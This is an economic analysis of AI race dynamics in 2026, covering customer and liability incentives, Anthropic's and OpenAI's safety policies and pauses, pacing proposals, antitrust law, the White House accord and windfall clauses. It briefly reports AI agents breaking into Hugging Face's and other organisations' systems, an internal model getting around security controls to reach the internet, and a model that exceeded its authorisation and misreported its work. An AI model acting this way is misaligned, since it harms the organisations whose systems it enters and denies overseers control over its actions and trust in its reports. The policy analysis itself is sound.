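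A large final prize can outweigh this penalty. If the chance of exposure is 50%, carelessness costs the team an average of $1 million a round in lost sales. If carelessness also wins the team all of a $100 million final prize instead of half, the team gains $50 million. Ignoring the risk of disaster, that gain exceeds the $10 million in sales the team loses over ten rounds, but is only half of the $100 million it loses over 100 rounds. Customers therefore restrain developers better in a long contest for ordinary sales than in a short race for one big prize.

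Customers also care most about harm to themselves. A business will pay more for a coding agent that doesn't delete its files, but it gains little from paying for a small reduction in a danger that everyone shares. Similarly, although plane crashes are highly visible, a 1988 study by Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found that an airline's shareholders lost much less after a serious accident than the accident cost society.

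Liability can make a developer pay for harm to people who aren't its customers. If a careless release would earn an extra $1 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, full liability adds an expected cost of $2 billion and makes carelessness unprofitable. The developer would then have a reason to be careful even if its rivals weren't.

Liability works only up to the amount a developer can pay, a limit that the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986). If the company in the example had only $50 billion in assets and insurance, the expected cost would be $0.5 billion, and the careless release would be profitable again. Liability would add no incentive to prevent a catastrophe that left no working courts or companies.

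## Checking what companies did under competitive pressure

Race models predict that a developer will take fewer precautions when rivals are close, and will slow down alone only if it has a comfortable lead or expects the others to follow. Several decisions in 2026 offer a rough test of this. Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy, OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled a model, and Anthropic then postponed training its next one.

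### Promises that depend on rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that promise with a list of measures Anthropic plans to take alone and a more ambitious list for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Anthropic cited a collective action problem, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

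An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out what the company still promises. The first three rows below summarise those promises as of version 3.4 (July 2026), and the fourth describes a situation they do not cover.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
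| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Rivals are close and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least safety in the fourth situation. The first two promises may not apply yet either. The February version defined a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic has since revised that threshold, and in November it told investors it had not found that any current model exceeded its threshold for sharply accelerated progress.

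The race was close when Anthropic made the change. OpenAI had the top model on Epoch AI's index and slightly higher revenue that quarter, so the change fits the models' prediction. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another motive. Under the old policy, reaching a capability threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had reached one. Removing that penalty might make Anthropic more honest in its risk assessments.

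A commenter in *responsible scaling policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". The move greatly changes what the company guarantees, but it doesn't show that its precautions got worse. In April, Anthropic clarified that it might pause even when none of the three promises required it.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar clauses earlier. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that whether it adopted the measures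 might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's conditions are stricter, though the last is easy to meet if the other developer has almost no safeguards.

### OpenAI's pauses and its cancelled model

In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The next month OpenAI disclosed that for two weeks it had paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Miranda (2026), in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*, links the pause to risks that OpenAI had found in its next model, Astra. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* links the pause to the July attack and reports that it covered only models intended for release.

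OpenAI was behind at the time. Anthropic had the top model on Epoch AI's index, and its second-quarter revenue had been about 70% higher than OpenAI's. A company that is behind has a strong reason to cut corners, but OpenAI accepted the delay. In early September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which Standart reports came first on tests of mathematics, unfamiliar puzzles and complex professional work. Within days, spending on OpenAI's models through OpenRouter passed spending on Anthropic's.

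The pause therefore had no obvious commercial cost. If first place is worth $1.2 billion a month to a company of Anthropic's size, as estimated earlier, two weeks of it would be worth about $0.6 billion. That is too little to detect in a quarter when OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50%.

OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models again in late September. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) explains that an internal model had got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *OpenAI trì hoãn mô hình mới nhất*.

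A few days later OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better than earlier models at completing long tasks without human help. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within what it was authorised to do and on telling users what it had done.

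The cancellation probably hurt OpenAI less than it might seem. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra* reports that OpenAI planned to build later GPT-6 models from the same base model, and by mid-November it had GPT-6.2. In October, when GPT-6.1 Astra was due to be released, OpenAI gained no ground among Ramp's business customers, but spending on its tokens grew faster than spending on Anthropic's. These data don't show what GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned.

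They also don't show that OpenAI put safety ahead of sales. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, and releasing it could have driven customers away. OpenAI also announced the cancellation a day before its developer conference and a meeting of AI executives with President Trump, when another incident would have been especially embarrassing.

Each of the three decisions followed a security breach, a risk found in a model or a failed test. They are good evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay of weeks once it has seen a problem. But they provide little evidence of how much it would give up to prevent a danger that hasn't yet appeared, which is the choice companies face in race models.

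### Calls for everyone to slow down

In July 2026, employees of frontier laboratories published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adopted the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and warned that commercial incentives could cause "a race to the bottom". He said he was writing then because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and because he feared that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the entire internet.

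Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers with employee-level access. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic only to the first step. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a developer that slowed down on its own could lose some of that advantage.

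Rivals mostly agreed, at least in public. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and said companies needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start work on safety. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent auditors but said a handful of companies mustn't control the frontier.

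Governments were less receptive to the proposed slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Amodei's proposal came from the company that was winning and was about to sell shares. A leader has something to gain from a slowdown. If every developer worked at half speed, a follower would need twice as long to close the same gap, so a 90-day lead would last 180 days. The lead would then be worth roughly twice as much if it earned the same extra profit each month. Amodei may be sincere, but his proposal would also benefit his shareholders.

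Anthropic warned in its prospectus, filed six weeks after the essay, that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors. thezvi concluded from the filing that Anthropic would admit evaluators even if other companies didn't, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

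### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic had already stopped some work during the summer. On 30 July, it disclosed that its review of 141,000 test runs had found that Claude broke into three organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In a post of 31 August, "Improving our alignment and security efforts", Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its revenue growth slowed that quarter, but analysts attributed this to causes other than the pause.

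Anthropic made the larger decision on 30 November, when it moved the start of pretraining for its next model from that month to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press article, Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it if safety work hasn't progressed enough by January. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models because they didn't meet its standards.

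This goes beyond the company's policy and contradicts thezvi's prediction that Anthropic wouldn't slow down alone. It was also a precaution, unlike OpenAI's pauses. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of the typical 90-day lead.

The research group METR recently estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of work brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did in 2025. But Anthropic won't lose all of that progress, because smaller research projects are continuing and the company can apply what it learns from them when pretraining begins.

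Anthropic was well placed to accept the delay. It had just raised $81 billion, and in late October thezvi considered its product clearly the best available. It had also announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it had new models to sell. Chips that aren't training a model might also help serve customers, whose demand has exceeded Anthropic's capacity. This fits the theory that a lead gives a developer room for safety, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if it were behind and short of money.

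Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model in research to make future models more capable. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that safety research is exempt. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said the wait could grow over time. He wants the law to require 60–90 days.

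The 14-day version should delay research very little, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 10% faster, waiting 14 days loses 1.4 days of work, and waiting 90 days loses nine. But if each new model doubled the speed of research, the same waits would lose 14 and 90 days, so the rule becomes more restrictive as AI contributes more to research.

### How investors and rivals reacted

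Anthropic's shares rose $14.57 (15.9%) to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. Based on the valuations at its share sale, the rise added roughly $190–260 billion to the company's value, depending on whether options and restricted shares are included. By the earlier estimate, six weeks in first place would be worth about $1.7 billion.

The gap is far too large for the delay alone to explain. Investors may have concluded that Anthropic was confident in its lead, or that the legislation Amodei proposed in the same essay would hold back competitors. The share price had also been volatile, falling from about $97 at the first day's close to $91.88 before the announcement. At the very least, investors didn't punish the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the delay came amid growing criticism of Anthropic from the AI safety community,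 once its closest ally.

Safety depends more on whether rivals follow. Lotz reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. An essay requires much less sacrifice than a delay, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI will slow down in response. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. It chose those dates before Anthropic's announcement, so the releases aren't evidence of how it will respond, but they do show that it kept competing despite September's public agreement.

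Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission, but doesn't quantify either. He also acknowledges a tension in the company's strategy, since leading makes its example more influential but speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example pulls rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even the best current safety practices are inadequate. Judging by Anthropic's record, he thinks it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

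### How little companies disclose about safety spending

A direct test of race models would compare each developer's spending on safety and on capabilities as its lead changed. No leading developer publishes the figures needed for this. Amodei wrote in his September essay that Anthropic devotes "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising risks, but he didn't give the fraction. The $5.93 billion estimate of Anthropic's spending on research and internal computing in the first half of 2026 doesn't separate out safety work. Gan's model includes an assumption that developers use 5% of their computing power for safety. The same share of Anthropic's estimated spending would be about $300 million, but outsiders can't tell whether the true figure is a tenth of that or five times as much.

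The best recent figures concern staff. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic had reassigned dozens of technical employees to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. A hundred people is about 2% of its 5,300 employees, though a larger share of its researchers and engineers. Without knowing how many people already did this work, we can't tell whether the transfers increased the safety and security staff by a tenth or doubled it. The company also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

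A company can also miss a target it set publicly. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to that amount before OpenAI dissolved it.

Even with full accounts, someone would have to decide which spending counts as safety. Work that makes a coding agent follow instructions reduces one kind of risk and also makes the agent easier to sell. A developer under competitive pressure could therefore report a rising safety budget while shifting it towards work that customers pay for.

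### Whether customers reward safety

Anthropic was founded partly on the idea that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. According to Amodei, much of the pressure on competitors comes through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in that practice. He says the same "sometimes" happens with customers.

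Businesses have good reasons to want a model they can control. Suppose an agent saves its user $50 a task, but once in 1,000 tasks it does something unauthorised that costs $20,000 to fix. Those mistakes cost an average of $20 a task, so the agent is worth $30 a task. Halving the mistakes adds $10, as much as increasing the savings by 20%. The faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra were of this kind, so an ordinary commercial calculation could have led to the same decision.

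In Menlo Ventures' 2024 survey, companies that had changed models cited security and safety most often as a reason, at 46%, just ahead of price at 44% and performance at 42%. Menlo invests in Anthropic, which markets itself on safety. The survey also combined security and safety in one category, so a bank worried about leaks of customer records would have given the same answer as one worried about a model acting against its instructions.

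Customers' behaviour in the summer of 2026 is less encouraging. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack in July, but the share of Ramp's customers paying it fell by only 0.2 percentage points in August and rose by 1.1 in September. Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins nine days after OpenAI, and its share barely moved either. KTVU lists similar disclosures by Meta in August and Google in September, so customers who wanted a developer with a clean record had few alternatives. A serious incident at only one company would be a better test of whether customers switch.

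Safeguards that protect third parties can make a product harder to sell. Fable 5's filters may have contributed to its low sales, but its high price and data-retention rules also put customers off, so the size of the filters' effect is unknown.

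## Judging policies that change the reward for being first

Customers did little to reward caution in 2026, and Anthropic delayed its training at a time when a delay would do it little harm. To make developers careful in harder times, governments would have to change developers' incentives. A policy can do this by changing the size of the prize for being first, how much winning depends on speed, how long a lead lasts, or the consequences of neglecting safety.

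In Gan's scenario of three racing laboratories, cutting the prize from half of the laboratories' eventual earnings to a quarter lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Halving contest sensitivity has the same effect, because the incentive to race depends on the product of the prize and the sensitivity.

| Policy | What it changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Portability and shared standards | Less profit survives a lost lead | Customers may move to the leader faster |
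| Equal access to chips and cloud services | Leads get shorter | More companies may join the race |
| Price regulation | The prize shrinks | Prices are hard to set for a product that changes every few weeks |
| Windfall clause | The prize shrinks | The winner may refuse to pay |
| Common limit on pace | Speed wins less | Secret cheating pays, and antitrust law may forbid it |
| Audits and liability | Neglecting safety costs more | Speed pays as much as before |
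| Open publication | Leads get shorter | Published methods also help people who would misuse them |

### Keeping the market open

In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek think the market for frontier models tends towards natural monopoly. They therefore focus on keeping it contestable, meaning that a newcomer with a better product can still enter. They want regulators to watch for predatory pricing, lobbying that keeps newcomers out, and developers extending their power into neighbouring markets.

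The last of these matters most for the value of a lead. Suppose the developer of the best model also sells legal software and charges competing software firms more for access to the model. Its lead in models may last three months, but law firms that adopt its software could keep using it for years. A rule requiring equal access for all software firms would limit how much the developer continues to profit from its lead after the lead ends.

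Predatory pricing means selling at a loss to drive out rivals, then raising prices. American courts require proof that the price was below cost and that the seller could expect to recover its losses. Anthropic's 85% margin over serving costs in early 2026 makes such a case against it unlikely, unless a court counts training as part of the cost.

Vipra and Korinek also suggest that the most advanced developers may need to be regulated like public utilities, with reasonable prices, equal access and quality standards that include safety. By the earlier estimate, a company of Anthropic's size earns $1.2 billion a month from being first, half of it from higher prices. A price cap that removed this premium would halve the reward. But developers replace their models every few months, so if a regulator took a year to set a price, few customers would still be using the model it applied to.

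Portability rules would let customers take their chatbot's memory or their agents' instructions to another supplier. In the earlier illustration, a seven-week lead was worth $2.3 billion, plus $1.6 billion in slowly fading profit from customers who stayed. Portability could remove up to all of that $1.6 billion, but easier switching would also bring the leader more customers while it is ahead. If those customers raised its monthly profit during the lead by 70%, the gain would offset the loss of the full $1.6 billion.

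Better access to computing power would help followers catch up. Requiring cloud companies to supply every developer on equal terms would mostly help those already in the race. A public programme that put a new developer at the frontier would cost billions of dollars a year and would add another competitor to the race.

### What competition authorities have done

In June 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Justice Department divided responsibility for AI antitrust oversight. The FTC took the large software companies and the Justice Department took a large chip maker, according to Mondaq's *FTC And DOJ Divide Responsibility Over AI Antitrust Oversight*. Both were interested in deals that transfer a start-up's staff and technology without a formal merger, because these usually escape mandatory review. The next month, the two agencies, the European Commission and Britain's Competition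 and Markets Authority pledged to use their powers to protect competition in AI.

Competition authorities have recently focused more on how AI products are distributed than on who builds the best model. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that American, EU and British authorities are targeting AI bundling, in which a company ties an AI product to something customers already use. In December 2025, for example, the European Commission began investigating Meta's rule barring rival chatbots from WhatsApp's business service. The Commission has also rewritten its merger guidelines for the first time in 20 years.

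Courts have been reluctant to break companies up. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that in September the judge in Google's advertising case refused to order the company to sell part of its business, a year after the judge in the search case did the same. An AI developer that came to dominate its market could therefore expect restrictions on its conduct that would let it keep much of the reward for being first.

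### Whether more rivals make AI safer

More competition usually lowers prices, but in most race models it also reduces safety. The prices below extend the earlier Cournot example, in which serving a customer costs $2. The probabilities come from Gan's model, and the figure for one laboratory follows from his condition for racing.

| Number of laboratories | Price | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
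| 1 | $6.00 | 6% |
| 2 | $4.67 | 53% |
| 3 | $4.00 | 75% |
| 4 | $3.60 | 81% |

The argument for having fewer rivals is that each one bears more of the danger it creates, and fewer parties have to sign an agreement. Askell and colleagues also cite research in which a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed when its lead is larger.

But Vipra and Korinek warn that a dominant developer could gain too much influence over its regulators, and that a fault in one model could cause failures throughout an economy that depended on it. A monopolist's customers can't punish carelessness by leaving. The 6% figure also depends on the assumption that a single laboratory would slow down to protect its future earnings. If its managers underestimated the danger, there would be no competitor to offer a safer product.

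Allowing mergers is a poor way to improve safety. In Gan's model, going from three laboratories to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a common rule for all three lowers it by 69. And if developers expected the authorities to tolerate an eventual monopoly, the prize would grow. Raising the prize from half of the laboratories' eventual earnings to three-quarters increases the risk from 75% to 81%.

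More competition could reduce racing if it made the prize small enough. In Gan's model, the prize is 43% of total earnings when a fourth laboratory joins. By his formula, four laboratories would race no harder than three if competition reduced that share to about 32%. It is unknown whether a new rival would shrink the prize that much, because Gan keeps the prize's dollar value fixed.

### How a windfall clause would work

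In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to donate much of any extremely large profit. Bova and colleagues added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and a loser gets nothing, so enmity is 1 and safety is 0.2. Each firm then promises to donate half the prize, if it wins, to causes both firms partly care about. Each firm values a donated dollar at 60 cents, whichever firm donates it.

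1. The winner keeps 0.5 and values the donation at 0.3, for a total of 0.8.
2. The loser also values the winner's donation at 0.3.
3. The loser now gets 37.5% of what the winner gets, so effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625.
4. The leader's safety rises to 0.2/0.625, or 0.32.

| Share of prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Second firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
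| None | 20% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 50% | 32% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 87% | 100% | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Even the leader gains from giving away 87% of the prize, because it is then five times as likely to survive and collect the rest. Bova and colleagues find that firms benefit most from joining when the race is most dangerous.

These results depend on firms valuing the donations. If a donated dollar were worth nothing to them, the clause would shrink the winner's payoff without giving the loser anything, and safety would stay at 0.2. Paying the money to the losing firms would work even if firms cared only about profit, but it would create an antitrust problem. In 1969 the US Supreme Court ruled against two Tucson newspapers for pooling their profits.

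A firm that doesn't sign would still benefit from the safer race, so Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only when every competitor has signed. Enforcing the clause is harder, because a company with transformative AI might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts, and it would have to keep its promise exactly when breaking it was most profitable.

OpenAI's history shows that a similar promise can disappear much earlier. As Vipra and Korinek describe, OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised any profit above the cap to its nonprofit parent. A reorganisation in October 2025 replaced the cap with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit received about 26% of them.

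A windfall clause also wouldn't affect competition for ordinary leads. The original proposal's example of a windfall is profits above 1% of world output, which is now more than $1 trillion a year. The prize of $1.2 billion a month, or about $14 billion a year, is far below that.

### Limiting the pace for everyone

A laboratory that slows down alone reduces only its own contribution to the danger, and its rivals keep most of their reasons to hurry. In Gan's model, if one of three laboratories limits capability research to 10% of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%. If all three do so, it falls to 52%.

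A voluntary agreement to limit pace would be fragile. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation easier, and one is that nobody gains much by cheating. A pace limit meets this condition poorly because it leaves every laboratory's relative position unchanged, so a laboratory that secretly sped up would still improve its odds of winning.

The form of the limit also determines who benefits. An equal slowdown makes a lead last longer. But if every developer has to stop at a fixed level of capability until its system passes certain safety tests, followers can catch up while the leader waits. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes such checkpoints as one form Amodei's proposed coordination could take. A leader that supports only an equal slowdown would give up less than one that supports checkpoints.

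### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, such as those that fix prices, and judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against their harm to competition. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement on the pace of AI development as a restriction on output and condemn it automatically. A joint investment in safety research would look much better to a court if each company still chose its own development schedule.

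Safety is a weak defence for an agreement not to compete. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law doesn't allow companies to decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

AI companies could reply that a pace limit doesn't restrict output in the usual sense. In Gan's model, the common rule moves computing power from research to customers, who get roughly twice as much of it. They would get more use of today's models but wait longer for better ones. Gan thinks such limits deserve different treatment from agreements on price or output, but says his model doesn't prove that an exemption would be harmless.

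In September Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law to allow some safety conversations. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller developer, objected that a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need a waiver to talk about safety.

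Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by October the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Either the companies had broadened their request since Amodei's essay or the two accounts describe it differently.

Antitrust law already allows a good deal of cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points to a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward cited the statement in September and offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the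 waiver debate suggests. But the 2014 statement doesn't cover agreements about release dates, training investment or the pace of development.

Companies have little official guidance on how far they can cooperate. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. One research group suggested protecting joint research by companies with a combined market share below 25%. That wouldn't help the companies that matter most, since OpenAI and Anthropic together have 86% of API spending in Menlo's survey.

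AI Central also gives a reason for the officials' suspicion. A company that helps set a safety threshold influences when its competitors' models can pass it.

New antitrust guidance would limit only federal agencies, so private plaintiffs could still sue. The Legal 500 reports that one lawsuit already accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow AI. Congress has partly protected registered research ventures and standards bodies. Courts judge them by the rule of reason, and if they lose, they pay actual damages instead of triple damages.

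EU law explicitly prohibits agreements that limit technical development, unless their benefits reach consumers and they restrict competition no more than necessary. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. A pact to slow AI development for safety would have a better claim to the exception, but the companies would have to show that the slowdown was necessary.

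Legislation would avoid most of these problems. American companies may lobby together for a limit on pace, and they could comply with a limit imposed by Congress without making any agreement with each other. A law could also punish cheating, which a voluntary agreement can't.

### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

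- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking other systems
- have an internal team check that the controls work
- have an independent outsider assess the controls
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but didn't sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms by saying that companies should press ahead and police themselves.

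The accord sets no rules on how fast companies may develop AI. Gan argues that it won't slow the race, because a laboratory that speeds up gains as much as before. In his model, if audits made safety research 25% more productive and the laboratories kept their pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up in response, it falls only to 66%.

Gan's model leaves out customers and courts, so it may understate what audits can do. If customers left after seeing a bad audit, a company that neglected safety would lose sales. Askell and colleagues point out that buyers can't easily judge the safety of a complex model themselves, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish their results. It also doesn't give the outside assessor the power to delay a release, a power that would directly affect speed.

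Published audits could also help companies trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint at moderate risk depends on each firm noticing quickly when the other speeds up. A report that goes only to a company's own board doesn't help its rivals notice.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability deters carelessness only up to the amount a company can pay. Compulsory insurance would raise that limit and make the company pay before an accident happens. If a developer had a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, a fair premium would be $500 million a year. Precautions that halved the chance would save the developer $250 million a year.

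If first place is worth $1.2 billion a month, that equals the value of about six days in the lead. An insurance incentive of this size would cover the cost of better controls but not of a long delay. The incentive would be stronger for larger dangers, but insurers may not cover them. American nuclear operators have to buy insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these cover only about $16 billion.

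A shared fund also weakens each company's incentive to be careful. If three AI developers split the cost of any accident equally, a careless one pays a third of the damage it causes. Charging the responsible company more would restore some of that incentive.

### Publishing research

In Gan's model, complete and immediate publication of capability research slows the race as much as a common rule does. Partial publication would still reduce the reward for being first. If it cut the median lead from 90 days to 30, the value of a lead to a company of Anthropic's size would fall from about $5 billion to $1.7 billion, assuming the company kept no advantage after the lead ended.

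The smaller reward for being first would also weaken the incentive to pay for research. That would slow dangerous work but also useful work, and it would leave developers with less money for safety.

Misuse is the more serious objection when a developer publishes the model itself. Vipra and Korinek note that open models reduce concentration but are easier for malicious actors to abuse. Anyone who has downloaded a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back.

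Publishing only safety methods has fewer drawbacks. Followers could adopt the same precautions without paying to develop them, and antitrust officials are most willing to accept the sharing of this kind of technical information. But when a safety method also improves the product, publishing it would help followers catch up, so a leader would have some reason to keep its best methods private.
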